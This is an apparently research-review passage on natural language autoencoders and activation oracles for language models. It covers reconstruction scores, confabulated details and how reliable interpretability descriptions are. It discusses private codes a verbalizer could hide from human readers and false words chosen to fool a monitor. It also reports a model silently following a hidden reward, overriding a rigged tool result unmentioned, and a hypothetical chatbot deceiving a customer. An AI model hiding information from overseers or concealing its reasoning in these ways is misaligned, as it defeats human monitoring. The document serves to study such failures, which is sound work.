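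The second explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the text. If Claude tends to invent a European origin for Latin American crafts and a wrong dosage for medical articles, a reconstructor can learn to infer the real subject from the type of false claim. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote.

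Both explanations may be correct. The experiment with final paragraphs shows that those paragraphs alone can support a high score, but not that the false-start NLA relied only on them. Training with summaries that also misquote the last word would help distinguish the two explanations. If the FVE still rose to nearly 0.70, the false claims themselves would have to carry much of the information.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

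A description can pick out one activation among thousands and still be wrong about it, just as "the man in the red hat who owns the bakery" can direct someone to the right person at a party even if the bakery belongs to his brother. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* applies this distinction between identifying and characterizing to NLAs, using the example of a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state, while the second characterizes it by claiming it has a certain role in the model's computation.

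If the first clause of a description already contains everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged, so the score is no evidence that the second clause is true. If the second clause does change the reconstruction, the reward depends only on whether the vector moves closer to the target. A false claim about the state's purpose, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would earn the same reward if its wording brought the vector just as close.

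This argument shows what the score could fail to detect. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B actually fails in this way, using activations from real conversations between users and a chatbot. Each test presents a set of candidate descriptions c of an activation h, and the NLA's own reconstructor R scores them by

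score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

A human reader would have a harder task, because this calculation uses the original activation.

The first test compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the right description scored better in all 320 comparisons. In a separate test with 40 activations to choose from, the reconstructor matched the description to the correct activation 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

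The second test compared the original descriptions with copies in which another language model had changed one claim. For one conversation, for example, the only change was from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Changing two or four claims didn't make the false versions clearly easier to reject.

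This is partly because the reconstructor's vectors are typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation, while changing one token moves them by only 1.6 degrees. Most of that movement is sideways, neither towards nor away from the target, so making one claim false increases the error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Lightly paraphrasing the text while keeping every claim increases the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as making one claim false.

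Denamganaï did find that the score slightly favored the truth. When software replaced a word mechanically, without necessarily changing a claim, the original text scored higher than the edited version about half the time under six replacement methods. False claims outscored the original slightly less often than these mechanical edits did, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Denamganaï's test may make the NLA look worse than it is, because it treats the verbalizer's original description as true and the altered copy as false. If the original claim was already invented, both versions are false and the reconstructor has no true version to detect. Since NLAs invent many specific details, this could account for some of the near-chance result. Repeating the test using only claims that the conversation confirms would show how much. The sample is also small, with 35 conversations in the one-claim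 test, and covers only claims about the conversation, not about what the model was planning.

The text may also omit information in the activation, even when it identifies the activation well. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports that linear probes always beat the verbalizer's text on classification tasks because the text leaves so much out.

### Private codes

A private code is information that the verbalizer passes to the reconstructor but that a human reader cannot see. Garbled text is an obvious case, but fluent text can contain a code too. The verbalizer might write "big" for legal texts and "large" for medical ones, or put its paragraphs in a different order for each. It might also mention a market whenever the story takes place in a forest.

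Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. They paraphrased the descriptions, which should destroy a code carried by the exact wording, and shuffled the points, which should destroy one carried by their order. They also translated descriptions into French, which changes nearly every word. All three changes caused only small drops, and the drops didn't grow as training went on. They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs.

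Two harsher rewrites did lower the FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One removed contradictions from the description, and the other shortened it to two or three sentences. The researchers don't count these drops as evidence of a code, because both rewrites delete information that any reader could see. That is reasonable, but when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so some of the information lost in the first rewrite may have been in false claims.

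Tests on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by researchers outside Anthropic support the same conclusion. Denamganaï had another model rewrite descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of that distance, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on word choice. This is unsurprising because shuffling also destroys an English sentence's meaning.

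Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, subjected the same NLA to more kinds of damage. The score here is a cosine similarity rescaled so that mismatched pairs of descriptions and activations score 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

| Change to the description | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
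| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Hide content words | 0.04 | 4% |

If most of the information were in a code that depended on particular words, replacing words with synonyms would have removed most of the score. Most of the score remains, so the reconstructor mainly uses the meaning of the content words. But the average can hide exceptions, such as the 5% of paraphrases in Denamganaï's tests that moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to another activation's description. Nothing in the text showed which paraphrases would do this. Ordinary paraphrases also lower the score slightly, and a code that adds only a little to the score could go unnoticed in that loss.

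None of these tests can detect a code in the claims themselves. If the verbalizer writes "market" for every forest, a careful paraphrase still describes a market, a French translation uses "marché", and the reconstructor can still recover the forest, so the false description passes every test. The second explanation for the false-warm-start result would involve the same kind of code. To find such a code, researchers need to know the truth and check whether a reconstructor outside the pair would interpret the claim the same way.

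### Co-trained and independent reconstructors

Dingeto created these conditions with small language models trained on invented stories. Every story in the main set follows a template with blanks for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. Dingeto reads the activation after the object and before the activity. The story determines the name, place and object exactly. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't reached them yet.

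To find out which claims the reconstructor uses, Dingeto changes one claim c in the description z to a false alternative and measures the fall in the score:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The claim is "grounded" if the fall exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05. Grounding shows that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which may still be false. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and would go on to paint and find a shell. This description scored 0.94, with the following effects for its claims:

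| Claim | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

Three false claims accounted for most of the measurable effect on the reconstruction score, and the only true claim contributed little. "Paint" is especially revealing because the activation contains nothing about the later activity that the word could describe. The verbalizer was using that part of the sentence to pass other information to the model that reconstructs the activation.

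To check that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the pair's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded positions that were grounded fell from 53–89%, depending on the run, to 8–23%. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the drop didn't happen simply because the new reconstructor was worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased stories, gave similar results.

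Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two sets of stories. They disappeared when Dingeto changed how the target model was trained so that the chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. This suggests that the verbalizer is more likely to use a code when the facts are hard to recover from the activation.

The stories have a tiny vocabulary and a fixed structure, which may make it unusually easy to develop a code, whereas a large language model warm-started on English summaries already has a shared vocabulary that works. These experiments therefore show that the standard objective can produce codes in fluent sentences, but not how often this happens in large NLAs. Training a second reconstructor for a large NLA on descriptions by other models would be more informative than further paraphrasing.

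Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The score seems to come mainly from the overall subject. The other 98% of the claims may still be true, since a true claim can also be irrelevant to the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is there. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, a related method recovered it only 28% of the time.

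The figure also depends heavily on clean edits. A judge model that Dingeto rejected often rewrote the words around the intended claim, and changed only that claim in 68.4% of cases. Its edits made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The judge used for the final result made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

An accurate text can score much worse than a partly invented one. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the source text itself instead of the NLA's description, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27, even though the source text is as accurate about itself as any text can be. Part of the drop, though Dingeto thinks less than half, comes from the reconstructor's training on NLA-style descriptions. The description may also state more directly what the activation emphasizes, such as the words likely to come next.

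Someone could exploit the weak connection between score and truth to mislead a reader. In tests on a small model, Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with words absent from the text. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but one chosen to keep the score high lowered it by only 0.022. A monitoring system that accepted high-scoring descriptions would miss most false words chosen this way.

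### Evidence that the descriptions mean something

NLA descriptions can still be informative despite these failures. On the known-answer tasks described earlier, the Claude NLAs generally revealed more as their FVE rose. This is compatible with the Qwen run in which the share of plausible claims fell, because the known-answer tasks test only whether a description reveals a particular fact, while the share of plausible claims covers every claim in it. If a verbalizer adds one revealing fact and several inventions, its task results can improve while its share of plausible claims falls.

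Reconstruction error also depends somewhat on whether the claims in a description are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and measured how much the error increased. Deleting true claims increased it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results varied so much between texts that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

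*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets the same result as a sign that the score measures closeness to the right vector. True claims about a text are usually closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated false claims. True claims therefore score better on average, but the score does not test whether a claim is true. The deleted claims were all about the source text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is planning a rhyme".

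Steering experiments do test such claims, and they provide better support. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description of a token at the end of the formula did. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of this token and, as in the rhyme experiment, steered the model with the resulting difference, averaged over the five.

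Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and its answers were always numbers. In the rhyme experiment, the edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, since the word appeared in both the edited description and the output. The edit in this experiment contained no odd numbers, so the change in behaviour is harder to explain that way. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus picks an even number, and the effect doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

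This result also suggests that the reconstructor uses at least the words "reward" and "penalty" in their ordinary sense. If the words had unrelated meanings in a private code, swapping them would be unlikely to change the model's behaviour in the direction an English reader expects.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about the original description. The difference vector depends on what the researchers write into the text, so it might steer the model towards "penalty" even if the description had been wrong about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the related possibility that Opus reacts to the added vector much as it would to a prompt that says even numbers bring a penalty. The state would then affect which number Opus chooses, but it could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because all three would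 respond to steering in the same way.

The same paper suggests using this procedure to check individual claims. A researcher edits one claim about the state's role and compares the reconstructions before and after. If they are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. If it does, this supports the claim, because the target model's behaviour, unlike the reconstruction score, doesn't come from the pair that produced the description.

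## Invented details in the descriptions

Researchers test few of the claims in a description with steering experiments. Usually a reader has only the source text and the description, and comparing them reveals many specific claims that are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from a passage about Korean historical records. The NLA for Opus 4.6 identified the subject correctly, but its description also included the claim that the passage refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the official chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea for five centuries, and the passage doesn't mention it.

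### What counts as a confabulation

A confabulation is a specific claim that the source text or the activation does not support. One can support a claim when the other does not, so there are four cases: both support it, only the text does, only the activation does, or neither does.

| Case | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| False about the input text | The passage cites the Korean chronicle | Reading the passage |
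| False about the activation | The vector encodes a name that it has in fact lost | A probe or an intervention |
| True of the text, but guessed | The passage mentions a king, inferred only from its being about a dynasty | Checking whether the claim depends on the activation |
| About what the model "thinks" | The model suspects that it is being tested | Only indirect evidence |

Checking claims against the text wrongly rejects some and wrongly accepts others. When an NLA described the writer of an English prompt as a Russian speaker, a strict judge would have called that an invention because the prompt didn't say so, but it was the most useful claim in the description, since the model went on to answer in Russian. A lucky guess about a king counts as correct even if the verbalizer got nothing about a king from the vector. The share of claims that the text supports can therefore be higher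 or lower than the share that are true of the activation.

Denamganaï similarly distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the model's whole computation, such as its plans. Only truths about the input can be checked without already knowing what the model knows. The general difficulty, called eliciting latent knowledge, is that nobody has an independent copy of the model's knowledge to compare with its reports. This is why published error rates for NLAs almost all concern the input text.

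### Accuracy of themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on passages resembling pretraining data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description. Haiku also judged whether the passage supported each claim and classified the claim by specificity as a theme (for example, that the content concerns Joseon records), an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong) or a detail (an alleged quotation). The researchers describe Haiku's judgements as generally reliable, though it sometimes miscategorises claims.

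The researchers who trained NLAs on false summaries report that claims about themes were right 64% of the time, claims about entities 28% and claims about details 24%. Most of the false claims, like the Korean chronicle, were still related to the passage.

A success rate of 24% is too low to make the quotations reliable, but it is far better than chance, since someone inventing quotations with no knowledge of the passage would almost never be right. Knowing the theme would make guesses more accurate, so the figure doesn't show how many of the correct details came from the vector and how many from good guesses.

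*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* applies a stricter procedure to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, splits each description into claims and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the passage. It must quote the passage to label a claim as supported or contradicted. Reasonable inferences from the passage count as supported. The count excludes predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation. A second judge receives only the description and picks the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates.

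| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text those claims occupy | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

For every model, more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions fail the check, but a reader can use the descriptions to pick the right continuation from ten candidates almost every time. Both can be true if the other nine candidates come from unrelated passages, because the reader then needs only the topic and the last few words, which NLAs usually get right.

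### Why themes survive and specifics do not

Part of the difference is logical. Any passage that cites the Joseon chronicle is about Korean history, but most passages about Korean history don't cite it. A broad claim is therefore true at least as often as any specific claim that implies it. Denamganaï measures how much a claim c commits itself to by

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations of which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is always true and scores zero. As an invented example, a theme that fits one passage in 1,000 scores 6.9, and a named source that fits one in 100,000 scores 11.5. To name the source reliably, the verbalizer has to get two-thirds more information out of the vector.

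The vector is also more likely to contain the theme than a specific name. The topic of a passage affects nearly every word that follows, so it is useful at every token. A name from three paragraphs back is rarely useful, and when it is, attention can retrieve it from the token where it occurred. Reconstruction training also favors the theme, because a theme usually accounts for more of the vector's length than a single name does.

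Some descriptions seem to preserve only part of a detail. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the passage gives the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the sentence states somebody's real name, but it gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Each contains "ell", as Grizzell does, and the last also shares its "zell" ending. The verbalizer may have recovered part of the spelling and completed it differently each time.

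The description of the carrot couplet has the same pattern. It quotes five versions of the opening line, in which somebody grabs, snatches or picks up the carrot, and none of them matches the prompt. The versions all have an animal taking a carrot in light verse, and that is roughly what the verbalizer got right.

### Where the inventions come from

If a detail is missing from the activation, the verbalizer can only leave it out or guess. This must explain some inventions, because one vector can't store a long passage word for word. It doesn't explain all of them, because in Chalnev's arithmetic test a linear probe recovered a digit that the verbalizer always got wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that their method, AVPO, recovers up to 9.3 percentage points more detail than the strongest earlier method, and up to 17.1 points more of the gist, which would mean that earlier methods missed information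 the activations contained.

The explanation format discourages the verbalizer from leaving out details that the vector lacks. The prompt for Anthropic's verbalizers specifies four or five snippets per explanation, so even if the vector contains only a theme and a last word, the verbalizer still has several snippets to fill. The evidence that this causes invented details is only circumstantial. A direct test would be to train a verbalizer that can stop after one snippet and check whether the proportion of false claims falls.

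The verbalizer fills gaps with the kind of text it tends to produce as a language model. If the theme is Joseon records, for example, the dynasty's official chronicle is an obvious detail to add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain, because it is a full language model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether such descriptions tell a reader anything special about the target model. Later work cites them for the finding that a description can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

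The two models' knowledge is hard to separate when the verbalizer began as a copy of the target. Opus 4.6 may itself associate Joseon records with the chronicle, and its activation may contain that association in preparation for predicting the title. The claim that the passage cites the chronicle would then misreport a real association in the activation as a fact about the text. A probe for the chronicle's name could detect this, but comparing descriptions with the text can't.

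The verbalizer learns to state details during the warm start, when it is trained to reproduce summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for these summaries suggests including specific examples from the text. For a passage on a Korean political purge of 1519, Opus gave the date of the arrests and quoted a section header, a line of dialogue and the unfinished title at the end. Opus could include these details because it had the passage, but the verbalizer must learn to produce the same summary from a single vector.

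Suppose the vector narrows a name down to ten equally likely candidates, and the training summary always gives the right one. Supervised training rewards the verbalizer for the probability it assigns to the summary's words, so it does best by giving each candidate a probability of 10%. When it later samples a description, it writes a wrong name nine times out of ten, as fluently as the right one. A phrase like "some Korean chronicle" would be safer, but training on these summaries does little to teach such phrases. The prompt encourages words like "often" and "typically" only for uncertainty about what comes next, not about what the passage contains.

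This cause has the best experimental support. In the Qwen2.5-7B run with ordinary summaries, only 21% of claims were plausible after the warm start, so most of the invention was there before reconstruction training began. A run that differed only in having false summaries ended with about a tenth as many plausible claims. The content of the summaries therefore strongly affects how much the finished NLA invents, but showing that quoting in the summaries causes the invention would require a run with summaries that mention only what a vector is likely to hold.

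### What the reward allows

Reconstruction training could remove these inventions, but it has little reason to. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* works out what the reward can respond to. Consider all the activations for which a verbalizer might write the description z, each scaled to length one, and let μ(z) be their average. The best possible reconstructor answers with a vector of length one in the direction of μ(z), and its expected error is

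2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

If the activations behind a description are similar, their average is long and the error is small. Nothing else about them affects the error.

If the verbalizer adds a name picked at random, regardless of the activation, the activations behind the longer description have the same average as before. The error therefore doesn't change once the reconstructor has learned to ignore the name, and the only drawback is the space the name takes up. The KL penalty may even help keep invented names in the descriptions, since dropping names altogether would be a departure from the warm-started style. Competition for space works against them, which is how the pointless sentence about Carthage disappeared, but a name that varies with the topic can still help the reconstructor a little.

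The paper's own example shows that accurate information can go unrewarded. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description correctly narrows the direction to "east or west". This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the description. Because some accurate statements bring no reward, a verbalizer may use its limited words for something else. Real activations share a large common component and won't cancel out so completely, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how much it matters.

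Denamganaï's test with altered descriptions suggests that the penalty is weak in practice. The reconstructor scored the original description above a copy with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, so the altered copy would have received at least as much reward in about two cases in five.

The paper that derived the error formula also tested whether the reward matters, by retraining NLAs on three models with Anthropic's recipe and comparing them with versions that used a different reconstruction reward, based on denoising. Under the standard reward, the share of unsupported claims and the share of the text they occupied rose by up to 11 percentage points. Under the denoising reward, both stayed near or below their starting levels, and the descriptions remained about as useful. This suggests that the reward is a cause of the increase. According to the paper, however, other differences between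 the runs, such as how the models were run and served, limit how far the result can be attributed to the reward alone.

The paper also reports strong correlations between reconstruction and a "confabulation index" over training: 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. If R is the share of unsupported claims and D the number of writing defects per description, the index after t training steps is

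I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

The reported figures imply that R grew by at most about a sixth, while D at least roughly doubled, so the index mostly measures clumsy writing. Also, any two quantities that rise steadily during the same run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

### Whether training increases invention

The rate of false claims in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. They had reason to expect it to fall, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation, but the work on smaller open models contradicts this.

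| | Claude NLAs | Qwen run with ordinary summaries | Three retrained NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B |
| Length limit | just under 500 tokens | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Final FVE | 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | about 0.75 |
| Change during reinforcement learning | False claims roughly flat | Plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% | Unsupported claims rose |

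Model size may be part of the explanation. Among the four released NLAs, the share of unsupported claims is lower for Gemma-3-27B than for the two smaller models, but no lower for Llama-3.3-70B than for Gemma-3-27B. This comparison is between finished NLAs from different model families, and it doesn't show how the share changed during training. The increase during training has only been measured on models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

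The small dataset in the Qwen run probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the three retrained NLAs also became less accurate over training, even though they reached about the same reconstruction scores as Anthropic's released ones. The kind of training data could still matter. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same judge found 92.6% of claims unsupported in Anthropic's released NLA but 83.7% in the retrained one. Anthropic's version used conversations for half of its reinforcement learning and summaries written by a different model. The nine-point gap between the two is nearly as large as the changes over training.

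A strict judge can make every figure in a study look worse, but strictness alone can't produce a decline between two stages graded the same way. The grading can contribute to a decline if the descriptions change in a way that the rules treat as false. In the Qwen run, the judge had instructions to score nonsensical claims as 0. Writing quality usually declines during NLA training, so some of the fall from 21% to 7.6% may reflect claims that became garbled rather than false.

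The definition of a claim raises a similar problem. Suppose themes are right 64% of the time and details 24%, as for Opus 4.6, and these rates stay the same throughout training. If themes make up half of the claims at the start and a fifth at the end, overall accuracy falls from 44% to 32%, even though the verbalizer is no worse at either kind. These proportions are hypothetical, but a shift towards details is plausible because training does make descriptions more specific in another sense.

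The retrained NLAs provide evidence of that shift. The researchers paired passages that share most of their words but differ in one answer, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. A judge answered a question about one passage using only a description. Without a description, it performed at chance. With the matching description, it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% later in training. The descriptions became more useful for telling similar passages apart, but more of their claims became unsupported.

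Description length is another possible explanation. The small NLAs had 150 tokens and the Claude NLAs had more than three times as many, so the small ones were under more pressure to replace accurate but wordy statements with whatever helped reconstruction most. Running one judge over saved stages of a large and a small NLA, with the same length limit and separate scores for themes and details, would do much to settle the question. For now, there is good evidence that invention increases during training on small open models that start from ordinary summaries. Invention decreased only in the Qwen run that started from false summaries, where reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to just 0.7%.

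### Claims about what the model "thinks"

All of these error rates are for claims about the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out for their own results. Anthropic warns that the same problem could extend to claims about a model's internal reasoning, which can't be checked by rereading the prompt. The figures for the text, 24% for details and 64% for themes, don't establish how many of those claims are false.

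One case from the audit of Opus 4.6 comes close to a check on the descriptions. A user asked an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer instead of using the tool's.

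The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, which supported the claim about a stored answer. But the model had also attended to the tool's result, though less strongly. The descriptions were right about the general idea, but "instead of" was too strong. This resembles the pattern for claims about text, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it occurs.

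An NLA can get most names and quotations wrong yet rarely invent a claim that the model thinks it is being tested, so a general error rate is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular claim. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had a grader look for descriptions in which the model regards the situation as an evaluation. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged none of the 2,400 descriptions from the other 48 transcripts.

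Anthropic reports the claim for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The claim became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and less frequent when they steered it away. It also tended to become rarer when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions therefore reflect something that differs between tests and normal use.

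*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that none of this shows that the state is a belief. A state that only tracked whether a prompt sounded artificial or was laid out like a benchmark would respond to these changes in the same way, and the NLA might describe it as "this is a safety evaluation" because that is likely wording for a language model to produce. The two coding conversations fit this objection, since their topic was evaluations and the descriptions turned that topic into a claim about the model's own situation.

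It is unclear whether claims about thoughts should be less accurate than claims about text. Denamganaï calls the text the easiest case, which would make the error rates there a lower limit for claims about thoughts. The text is certainly the easiest to check. But the verbalizer might describe plans more accurately than it quotes text, because a model about to act on a plan benefits from keeping it in the current activation and gains little from keeping the exact words of an earlier sentence. On the other hand, the summaries in the warm start can only guess at thoughts, so the verbalizer was never trained on a verified example of one.

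A fluent account of a model's reasoning can also come from guessing what reasoning would fit. Researchers who looked for hidden reasoning steps in NLA descriptions of Gemma and Llama could not rule out such guessing. The real descriptions reconstructed the activations no better than a reasonable invention based on the problem and the model's answer could have. Even "rabbit" can be guessed from a carrot and a line ending in "grab it", so it takes the steering experiment to distinguish it from a lucky guess.

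## Vague answers, leading questions and guesses from nearby text

An activation oracle has more to guess from than an NLA, because it receives a question as well as an activation. A question such as "Is the model hiding something?" indicates what a plausible answer would be about. Oracles invent details as NLAs do, but they also have faults that come from their training data and the questions people ask.

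### What the training data rewards

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles for open models on this mix:

| Task | Examples | Share | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the words just before or after the activations | 600,000 | 60% | The missing words |
| Answer yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets | 336,000 | 34% | "Yes" or "No" |
| Answer questions about an instruction given to the model (LatentQA) | 64,000 | 6% | Usually a sentence |

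Half of the nearby-word examples come from web pages and half from chats. The longest passage to predict is 50 tokens according to the paper's appendix, but 20 according to its main text. Only 6% of the examples require a free-form answer to a question about the model, while the rest require the oracle to reproduce text or write one word. Nothing in the mix trains it to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

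Two-thirds of the yes-or-no examples supply only one activation, because an oracle given activations from the whole sequence could often take a shortcut by recovering the text and classifying that instead.

Bauer and colleagues trace much of the vagueness to the LatentQA examples. These ask for details of a complicated prompt, but those details often can't be retrieved from the activations, so training rewards guessing. The questions are also about the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning. When they replaced only this dataset, the oracle's answers became more specific, which supports their diagnosis.

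### Answers that fit any input

A vague answer is one so generic that it would suit most inputs. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) questioned the public oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B, on subjects from geometry to physics. A judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is the shorter workshop version of the study.

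In one case, Qwen had finished a sum and was about to check it again. The oracle's answer was that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which is true of almost any model checking a sum.

The value of an answer as evidence depends on how much more often the oracle gives it when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | claim true) / P(answer | claim false)

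If an oracle gives the same answer whatever the model is doing, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The answer may be correct, but the reader has no more reason to believe it than before asking.

More specific answers were often wrong. When Qwen was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle answered that Qwen was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Counting those arrangements is a standard textbook exercise on repeated items, so the oracle may have recovered the type of problem and supplied a familiar example. Other answers had no such connection to the problem, as when the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens during a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

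An oracle can give a vague answer even when it has extracted something. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained to hide one of 20 secret words. Each oracle answered 6,000 times in free text. The researchers also had each oracle score all 20 words and took the most probable one.

| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
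|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracle's free-text answers were wrong, it wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question, and almost never named another word on the list. In a third to a half of these failures, scoring the candidate words found the right one.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to competition between possible answers. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 30%, "moon" 20% and each of the other candidates less. It writes the generic answer "secret", although "moon" is the most probable of the actual candidates. Listing the candidates removes "secret" from the possible answers.

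A list of options only helps if it includes the right answer. An oracle made to choose from 20 words will pick one even if the word the model is hiding isn't among them, and an investigator looking for an unknown objective has no list to give it. The oracle's confidence ratings don't help either. The Gemma-2-9B oracle rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 on essentially every sample, and on Qwen3.6-27B the average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

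### Reading the text back

Text inversion means answering by recovering the words near the activation and reasoning from them, without reading any further internal state. As an invented example, suppose a sales chatbot's instructions say that a car's odometer has been rolled back, and the chatbot tells a customer that the mileage is accurate. A researcher takes activations from the end of that sentence and asks an oracle whether the model is deceiving anyone. The oracle could answer in three steps:

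1. It recovers a rough version of the conversation, with the rolled-back odometer and the assurance about the mileage.
2. It notices that the two conflict, as any reader of the transcript would.
3. It answers that the model is misleading the customer.

The answer is specific and correct, but the researcher could have got it by reading the transcript. Suppose instead that the chatbot learned about the odometer in training and the instructions don't mention it. The transcript then contains only an innocent-looking assurance, with no evidence for a "yes", so an oracle that relies on text inversion fails, as does a researcher who reads the transcript.

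Li and colleagues measured how well a model could answer from the text alone on the kind of test that researchers had used to support verbalizers. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer trained by the LatentQA method on Llama-3.1-8B's activations got 64% right on average, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the copy that received only the text did better, at 68% against the verbalizer's 61%.

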